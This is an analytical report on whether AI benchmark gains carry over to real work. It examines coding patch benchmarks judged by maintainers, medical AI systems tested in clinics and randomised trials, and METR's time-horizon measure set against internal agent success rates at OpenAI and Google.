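If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks are worth only 70 points, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have passed weak tests, happened to meet an unstated requirement, or reproduced a fix from its training data. Even if it passed every broken task, at least 50.3 points must have come from sound ones. The earlier model scored 23.3 points in total, so at least 27 points of the 57-point gain came from sound tasks.

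Memorisation could account for some of those 27 points. OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in its predecessor, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. However, Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since added footnotes about memorisation to their scores.

### Newer models and stricter graders

The newest model in METR's review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Most of the evidence on later models comes from graders that are stricter than the usual tests but do not involve maintainers reading the code.

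Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 security bugs from 84 projects. Many vulnerability-patching benchmarks check mainly whether the input that used to crash the program still does. Le and colleagues added the tests that the projects' developers had written for their own fixes. In one bug, the programming language PHP crashed when given a range of numbers with an unsuitable endpoint. A patch that rejects every mixture of types stops the crash, but only the developers' test shows that it also rejects the number 9.9 paired with the text "0", which PHP is supposed to accept.

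Claude Opus 4.7, the newest of three Claude generations in the study, stopped the crash in about 90% of cases and passed the developers' tests in about 61%, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026). Le and colleagues conclude that newer models are getting better at suppressing symptoms but not at satisfying the developers' tests. Their figures don't support that contrast, because the gap between the two rates narrowed from 33.9 points to 29.5 over the three generations. Success on the developers' tests therefore rose at least as fast as success at stopping crashes. The narrowing amounts to five bugs out of 112 and could be chance.

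A different gain in the same study did not carry over. Telling an agent how to build and test the project raised its success at stopping crashes in the C and C++ bugs by about 20 points, but the researchers found that such help did not bring the patches closer to what the developers wanted.

*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared the quality of code written by newer and older models. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 and the older Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108. On the 71 tasks both solved, two programs that check for security flaws and hard-to-maintain code found no consistent difference between the two models' patches. A pair of DeepSeek models gave similar results. Most of the differences measured by one of the programs were exactly zero, so that program may be insensitive to what a maintainer would notice in a short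 patch. If quality was unchanged, the newer model would still produce more acceptable patches because it solves more tasks.

FrontierCode, from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, is the most ambitious attempt to automate a maintainer's judgment. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and listed what a patch needs before they would merge it. A patch scores zero if it misses any requirement marked as a blocker, and meeting the other requirements adds to its score. Programs check what they can, and a language model judges matters such as readability. Another model can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose, which avoids the `get_annotation` problem.

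The blockers can be demanding. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For longer warnings, it used the function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output was the same, so a test of behaviour would have passed the patch. The patch still failed because the lines would go to different places if anyone later changed the function, which is a good reason for a maintainer to reject it.

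Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. In October 2026 Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version with new tasks and more blockers, so we can compare the same models on both versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
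| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 grew from 10.4 points to 27.8, while SWE-2's small lead over Grok 4.7 became a deficit. Both the tasks and the criteria changed, so it's impossible to tell from the table which caused these shifts.

These scores are weighted sums, not merge rates, and Cognition gives no score for human patches, which METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the time. Cognition also sells coding agents, and outsiders can't check its criteria because it keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. Epoch AI, which labels SWE-bench Verified "flawed", labels the earlier version "not enough info" in *FrontierCode 1.1*.

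Code can still turn out to be wrong after a maintainer approves and merges it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 pull requests by coding agents after popular projects had merged them, along with 5,044 by people in the same projects and period. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The same agent wrote 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes, so agents can often repair their own work once someone has noticed a problem. Barnett's main comparison is between agents and people, so it doesn't show whether newer versions of the agents need fewer fixes.

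Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests he receives. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026), he recalls that early AI fixes were fundamentally wrong and not worth merging, but writes that over the past year they have become roughly right. Contributors may have corrected the code before sending it to him, so the improvement he describes may be partly due to the people using AI as well as the models.

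## Medical AI in clinics and in the hands of patients

Medicine has two standard ways to test whether a promising result holds up in practice. External validation tests a system on patients from a site that supplied none of its training data. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the system to some patients or clinicians at random and compare their outcomes with those of the group that didn't get it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be luck is due to the system.

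External validation shows whether a model's predictions are still accurate at a new site, but an accurate prediction can be useless if the doctor already knew what it would say. A trial can show whether patients benefit. However, most trials compare care with an AI system to care without one, rather than a new version to an old one, so they test whether AI helps but not whether a better AI helps more.

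### Two versions of a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their health record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

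Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, but in 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it flagged 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis, and in most of those clinicians had already given timely antibiotics. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 elsewhere.

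One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a clue. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so some of the alarms gave doctors no new information.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version raised the alarms while the old one ran silently, so both scored the same patients.

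| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, worst to best site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with the alarm set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at all four sites, and Epic's figures for it (0.83 to 0.86) were close to what the hospitals found. This is a rare case in medicine where researchers measured an upgrade under real conditions and confirmed the gain.

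Every site had first tuned the new version on its own patients, so the study was not quite external validation, and a hospital that skips the tuning can't count on the same result. The alarms may also have made the new version look more accurate than it was. The study's definition of sepsis requires that a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm can prompt a doctor to order them. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

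The alarm threshold still varied widely between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set it at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss most of its cases or get far too many alerts. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saved lives. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

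### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

The sepsis model shows that accuracy can fall at a new hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues identified one way this can happen in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained image classifiers on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both, and kept X-rays from Indiana for external validation. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

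| Test images | Trained on NIH | Trained on Mount Sinai | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.717 | 0.733 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | | | 0.931 |
| Indiana | 0.725 | 0.756 | 0.815 |

The AUC of 0.931 on the mixed test is weak evidence that training on more varied data helped. The same model got only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each hospital's images separately, hardly different from the models trained at one hospital. It did better on the mixed test because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH ones did, so a model can do well by giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher score. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital from the image was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals.

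To check this explanation, the team built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the model did as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When it was roughly ten times as common at one, the model scored higher at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

Pooling training data from several hospitals can raise a model's benchmark score through a shortcut. Pooling may have done some good too, since the model trained on both hospitals also had the highest score in Indiana. But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each score there is uncertain by 0.07 or more, which is too imprecise to show whether pooling helped.

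### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A system can be accurate at a new site and still disappoint. Google built a classifier that checks photographs of the eye for retinal damage caused by diabetes, which can lead to blindness. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The classifier caught 97% of the cases that needed a referral, while the human graders caught 74%.

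Those images were all "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room dark enough for good photographs. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also kept patients waiting.

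The classifier itself seems to have worked adequately. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a later study of live screening in Thailand, reported an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease, compared with 93.5% for retina specialists. The problem in the clinics was that the system rejected some patients' photographs as ungradable. A more accurate classifier would have scored higher on the gradable images but would not have helped these patients. A better camera or a pair of curtains might have.

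### Patients with a chatbot

In Thailand a nurse operated the system. With a chatbot, the patient decides what to mention and what to make of the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how that goes in a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in Britain. (The study is also known by the blunter title *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.)

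Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and agreed on the right response to each. Participants imagined having the symptoms at home and had to say what condition might explain them and where to seek help, such as a GP or an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a web search. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

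| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | more often than chatbot users | about as often as chatbot users |

Tested alone, the chatbots named the condition 19 times out of 20, at least 60 percentage points more often than people using them did. People using the chatbots also named it less often than a control group using a search engine. This comparison is needed because the gap alone would not prove the chatbots useless, as people without them might have done even worse.

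The gap for choosing what to do is much smaller, about 12 points, partly because the models were not very good at this. Even if every participant had described the symptoms perfectly and followed the advice exactly, over 40% would have gone to the wrong place.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and chatbots. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that participants often didn't know which details mattered. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) gives an example from the brain-bleed scenario. One person mentioned a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly sent them to hospital. Another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and was told to lie down in a dark room. The chatbot also frequently named the right condition somewhere in the conversation,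 but the participant missed or forgot it, as one of the researchers, a GP, writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*.

The researchers read only about 30 conversations closely, so it's hard to say how common each problem was. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* attributes about half of the mistakes to user error.

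### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also tried two simpler tests, multiple-choice medical questions and conversations with simulated users, but neither predicted when a model would fail with real people.

The exam questions didn't predict how well the AI would work with patients because someone had already collected the relevant facts, such as a stiff neck, put them in medical language and left out most of the rest. Exam questions also don't require a patient to remember the answer afterwards.

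A simulated user has to hold a conversation, as a real one does, but it is a language model with the whole scenario in its instructions and is unlikely to overlook a diagnosis in the middle of a long reply. The simulated users identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real users. Simulated customers in τ-bench likewise made the support agents look better than they would with real customers.

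Developers are trying to make simulated patients more lifelike. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which describes a method for training medical AI, varies its patients' health literacy, so that one might mention "the little white heart pill" instead of atenolol, and makes some patients evasive. Varying the patients' instructions doesn't establish the paper's claim that they span the full range of realistic challenges. Researchers would have to compare the simulated conversations with real ones, and check that the models that do best with simulated patients also do best with real patients.

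Simulated patients are easier to defend when they are used only for preliminary testing. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a health assistant from the company Verily on simulated patients, which they present as a preliminary step before any clinical use. If an assistant gives dangerous advice to a cooperative simulated patient, there is no need to try it on a real one, but passing such a test is much less informative than failing it.

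### Are the results out of date?

The obvious objection to Bean and colleagues' study is that its models are old. OpenAI told CNA that the models now in ChatGPT are significantly better at health questions and that it has retired the one used in the study. CNA also quotes Ethan Goh of Stanford as saying that people may describe their own symptoms differently from invented ones. Someone in real pain might give more detail, or panic and give less.

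The GP answers in Business Standard that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems, but some of the evidence is mixed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examines a study in which ChatGPT sent 51.6% of emergencies to less urgent care than they needed. It tested six newer models on 60 reference cases presented in different formats. Average accuracy stayed between 79% and 84%, but on the four clearest emergencies, the share of answers that were not urgent enough ranged from 16.7% to 50.0% depending on the format. Four cases are very few, but the variation is a reason not to rely on any single figure of this kind, including the 51.6%.

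Another result from the same paper is more relevant to patients at home, who usually have only symptoms to report. When the cases used natural phrasing, all six models did better on cases that included objective findings than on cases with only symptoms. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 82.5% with objective findings and 65.8% with symptoms alone.

None of this involved real users, so we can't tell from it whether the newer models' gains reach them. They might, because a model that asks whether the headache came on suddenly no longer depends on the patient to mention it, and developers can train models to ask good questions. Bean and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment over time, and in other countries and languages. Testing an old and a new model with real users in the same trial would answer the question directly.

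Systems that lead the conversation have produced some encouraging results. Google's chatbot AMIE interviewed 98 real patients before urgent primary care appointments at a Boston hospital, and TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the supervising clinicians never had to step in for safety reasons. They clarified something in five cases and found one hallucination. The study had no comparison group, and every patient went on to see a doctor. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which patients became less uncertain and made more appropriate use of care after using an AI symptom checker. This is nearly the opposite of what Bean and colleagues found, but symptom checkers usually take the user through a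 series of questions, and a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised one.

### A second opinion for clinicians in Kenya

Clinicians may be able to use a model's knowledge even if patients struggle to. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of medical training and an internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the notes while the officer writes them. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one means there is advice to read, and a red one opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge.

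This design took several attempts. Officers had to click a button to use the first version and did so in only about 60% of visits, so the team made the check automatic. The automatic version initially showed too many red warnings for missing details of the patient's history, so the team relaxed the threshold. They also found that advice had to arrive before the officer explained the plan to the patient, because taking back a plan is awkward.

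*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors read a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, or about one fewer visit with a treatment error for every 14 visits. When GPT-4.1 did the grading instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%. That difference is a reason to be careful with AI graders, particularly when the grader and the tool come from the same company. OpenAI staff also co-wrote the study. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

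Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reported a stricter test in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without an almost identical tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts who read 2,000 of the notes again preferred the AI group's, and the odds that they agreed the treatment plan was appropriate were 1.71 times as high for that group. The trial found no significant difference in its main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days.

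Before adjustment, the failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group (2.2%) than in the control group (2.0%). But the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, one of which had 585 control patients and 90 in the AI group. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, that interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

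The tool may have helped patients despite this result. Nearly 98% of them had no treatment failure during the two weeks, which left little room for improvement, and detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The tool paid for itself in the narrow sense that spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents.

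Still, much useful advice seems to have had no effect. The experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of those cases. There was also no clear change in how often they prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure.

### Better notes or better care?

In both Kenyan studies, the experts who saw an improvement were reading notes. A tool that comments on notes will tend to produce fuller notes, and a reader can easily take a fuller note for better care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, designed a study in Nigeria that could tell the two apart:

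1. A community health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
3. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. The doctor then rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which.
5. Patients with relevant symptoms had laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, whether or not anyone had ordered them.
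6. Academic doctors who had never met the patients rated some of the plans from the written notes.

The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients. The academic doctors preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The laboratory results supported the examining doctors' assessment. The feedback led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions, and it did not significantly increase the number of cases detected.

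A grader who knew the case judged more critically than one working from a narrower record, as the project maintainers did in the coding study. If the researchers had relied only on the academic doctors' assessments, as most studies of this kind do, they would have reported a success.

The health workers were supposed to filter the feedback and had been trained to treat it as fallible. They followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly more likely than chance to pick the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. The Kenyan notes can't rule out that AI Consult improved only the paperwork, and the lack of a change in prescribing makes this more plausible. The health workers' results don't establish it, though, because AI Consult's users had different training, and the tool and prompt were different.

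### Breast screening in Sweden

The clearest success is in mammography. In standard screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to screening with AI. In the AI group, according to Lund University, a program marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

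Earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected with AI, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds and which screening may have missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

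ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction. That is too strong. The rates correspond to roughly 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11. What the trial established is non-inferiority, meaning that screening with AI was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Since it also saved nearly half of the reading work and, according to Epocrates, wrongly recalled no larger a share of healthy women, that is a real benefit even if the 12% turns out to be luck.

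### What the successes had in common

In the Swedish trial, the Kenyan clinics and the hospitals with the new sepsis model, the AI received its information automatically and checked every case. Unlike the participants in Bean and colleagues' study, nobody had to realise that they needed help or think of the right question. People at the site had also adjusted the system, by tuning the sepsis model on local patients or changing Penda's warning thresholds, and a trained person made the final decision.

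The Nigerian study had most of these features too, with feedback built into the record system, a prompt refined over a long pilot and a health worker in charge. It found hardly any improvement in care, so these features can't be sufficient. One difference is that a mammogram contains most of the evidence, while a clinic note contains only what the health worker thought to ask and write down. Abaluck and colleagues partly tested this by giving the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded. Its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

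The number of steps between the AI's task and the outcome probably also matters. A program that spots a tumour on a mammogram has done most of what the trial measures. Advice on a treatment plan helps only if it is right, the officer follows it, the patient takes the medicine, and the illness was not going to clear up by itself. Some of the gain can be lost at each step, and a trial that measures only the final outcome needs a very large number of patients to detect what remains.

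Apart from the sepsis study, none of this research compared an older model with a newer one, so Penda's managers would have to rely largely on benchmark scores when deciding whether to replace GPT-4o. They are unusually well placed to get better evidence, because AI Consult works with any model and they could randomise their officers between two.

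## AI agents in everyday professional work

Most office work has no outcome as clear as the cancers counted in a breast-screening trial. Office tasks also vary widely in size, so a success rate means little unless we know whether the tasks would take a person minutes or days. METR therefore measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, and its chart of the results is perhaps the best known of AI progress. In late 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable figures for work inside their own companies, where agents did far worse than on METR's tasks.

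### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation, which uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
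2. An agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for cheating and correct the scores.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.69, the odds of success halve each time the length doubles. An agent with a horizon of eight hours then has even odds on an eight-hour task, odds of 2 to 1 on a four-hour task and 4 to 1 on a two-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is two hours.

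The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long the agent works; agents usually finish several times faster. Agents complete some tasks of that length more reliably than others, so the chance of success is not 50% on every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

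By early 2026, models were becoming too capable for the existing tasks to measure well. Lee reports that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours because so few tasks were hard enough to show where it would start to fail. METR added longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

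METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But if METR's contractors were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Because this error would multiply old and new horizons by the same amount, it would not change the doubling time. The doubling time would be affected if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

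Multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

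### How the tasks differ from a job

METR has listed five systematic differences between its original tasks and real ones, most of which Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes against it:

- A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended problems or sensible value judgments.
- The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require it to economise on a limited resource.
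- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The surroundings mostly stay as they are unless the agent changes them.

METR's contractors start a task without prior context, as a new hire would, while most employees already know their project and can finish the same work much sooner. METR says an eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do what an experienced professional does in a day.

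The benchmark measurements establish that agents have rapidly become able to do longer pieces of well-specified software work, which some people are paid to do. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. But METR's own results support his view that the differences between the benchmark and real work matter. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program.

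The November update included some work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found, however, that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these results show weaknesses in current models and are not evidence that progress on such tasks has stopped.

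### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

OpenAI's researchers hand much of their daily work to coding agents, and the company has published how often the agents succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, gives these rates for tasks that agents completed without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
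| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates differed more between types of work than between these task lengths. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for serving models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure.

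These rates rest on OpenAI's estimates of how long a person would have needed and whether the agent succeeded, rather than on a fixed set of tests. They depend heavily on what counts as success. Fortune (2026) pointed out that more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's first report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, had needed at least one human intervention. The November figures in the table don't count such cases as successes. OpenAI also changed its method between the two reports, so their rates can't be compared directly.

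The September charts excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, according to The Rundown AI. Suppose an agent clearly succeeds at 35 of 100 tasks, clearly fails at 45 and leaves 20 in doubt. Its success rate is 44% if the doubtful tasks are excluded, 35% if they were all failures and 55% if they were all successes. A ten-point rise between two months could therefore come entirely from clearer records. Doubtful outcomes are a problem in this work because assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, as TechRadar notes from the November report.

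The trend has another weakness. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. For example, if they gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks in March but four monitoring tasks for every serving-code task in October, the average success rate would rise from 52% to 68% even if the rates for each type of task stayed at 79% and 25%, respectively.

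The mix may also shift the other way, because once agents are reliable at simple jobs, researchers may start giving them vaguer and harder ones that would take a person just as long. This would hide part of the improvement, as in the email example, where users brought harder requests to the better model. OpenAI could narrow the possibilities by publishing the March and October rates for each kind of work, which outsiders could then reweight to a constant mix.

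Researchers also used far more computing power. By October each ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, and the median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. Agents that work longer or check each other's results may succeed more often even if the model is no better. This is still a gain for OpenAI's managers, though an expensive one, but a company that bought the new model without the extra computing power would not get all of it.

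### A gap of more than thirtyfold

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with METR's benchmark trend. He reports that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published for a single period with its model Gemini Argon. Extrapolations of METR's chart imply task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that charts like METR's are badly misleading about what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing.

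His figure of 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. The comparison still combines several largely unrelated differences.

Naam's benchmark horizons are extrapolated, which may be a weakness. They rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points, so a model ten points ahead of another should have a horizon four times as long. Multiplying out Naam's ratios gives benchmark horizons of 8.8 hours for the comparison with OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google. The longest 80% horizon on the chart he reproduces is four hours, measured for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. With that figure as the benchmark horizon, the gaps are 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for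 Google.

But Mythos Preview is older than the models that OpenAI's researchers were using in October, so the smaller gaps are probably too small. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, METR's newer 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of nearly seven hours. That is close to Naam's extrapolations, so they don't seem to be the main problem.

The difference between contractors and experts could explain much more. Naam cites an estimate that an expert may finish a task up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. A task that METR counts as five hours long might then take half an hour for the OpenAI researcher who delegates it. If OpenAI's time estimates assume someone who knows the project, and if the full factor of ten applies, the gaps shrink to about 3.3 and 4.1. But ten is the top of the range, and nobody has measured the difference by having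 METR's contractors do OpenAI's tasks.

METR also chooses tasks that are clear and possible, while a researcher may give an agent a vague instruction and expect it to ask questions. An agent that needs one answer has not finished on its own, even though a human colleague who asked the same question would be doing the job well. OpenAI's published rates include no comparable figure for people working from one set of instructions without help, and in the study of coding patches, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human ones. If people don't reach 80% by this standard even on short tasks, an 80% horizon holds agents to a level that people don't meet either.

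### The gap at 50% and at 80%

The size of the gap also depends on the success rate chosen. We can roughly reconstruct METR's curve from OpenAI's October rates, 46% and 35%, if we assign each group of tasks a typical length (2.8 and 5.7 hours). This gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 13 minutes. METR's 27 hours is 12 times as long, a large gap but much smaller than 33-fold.

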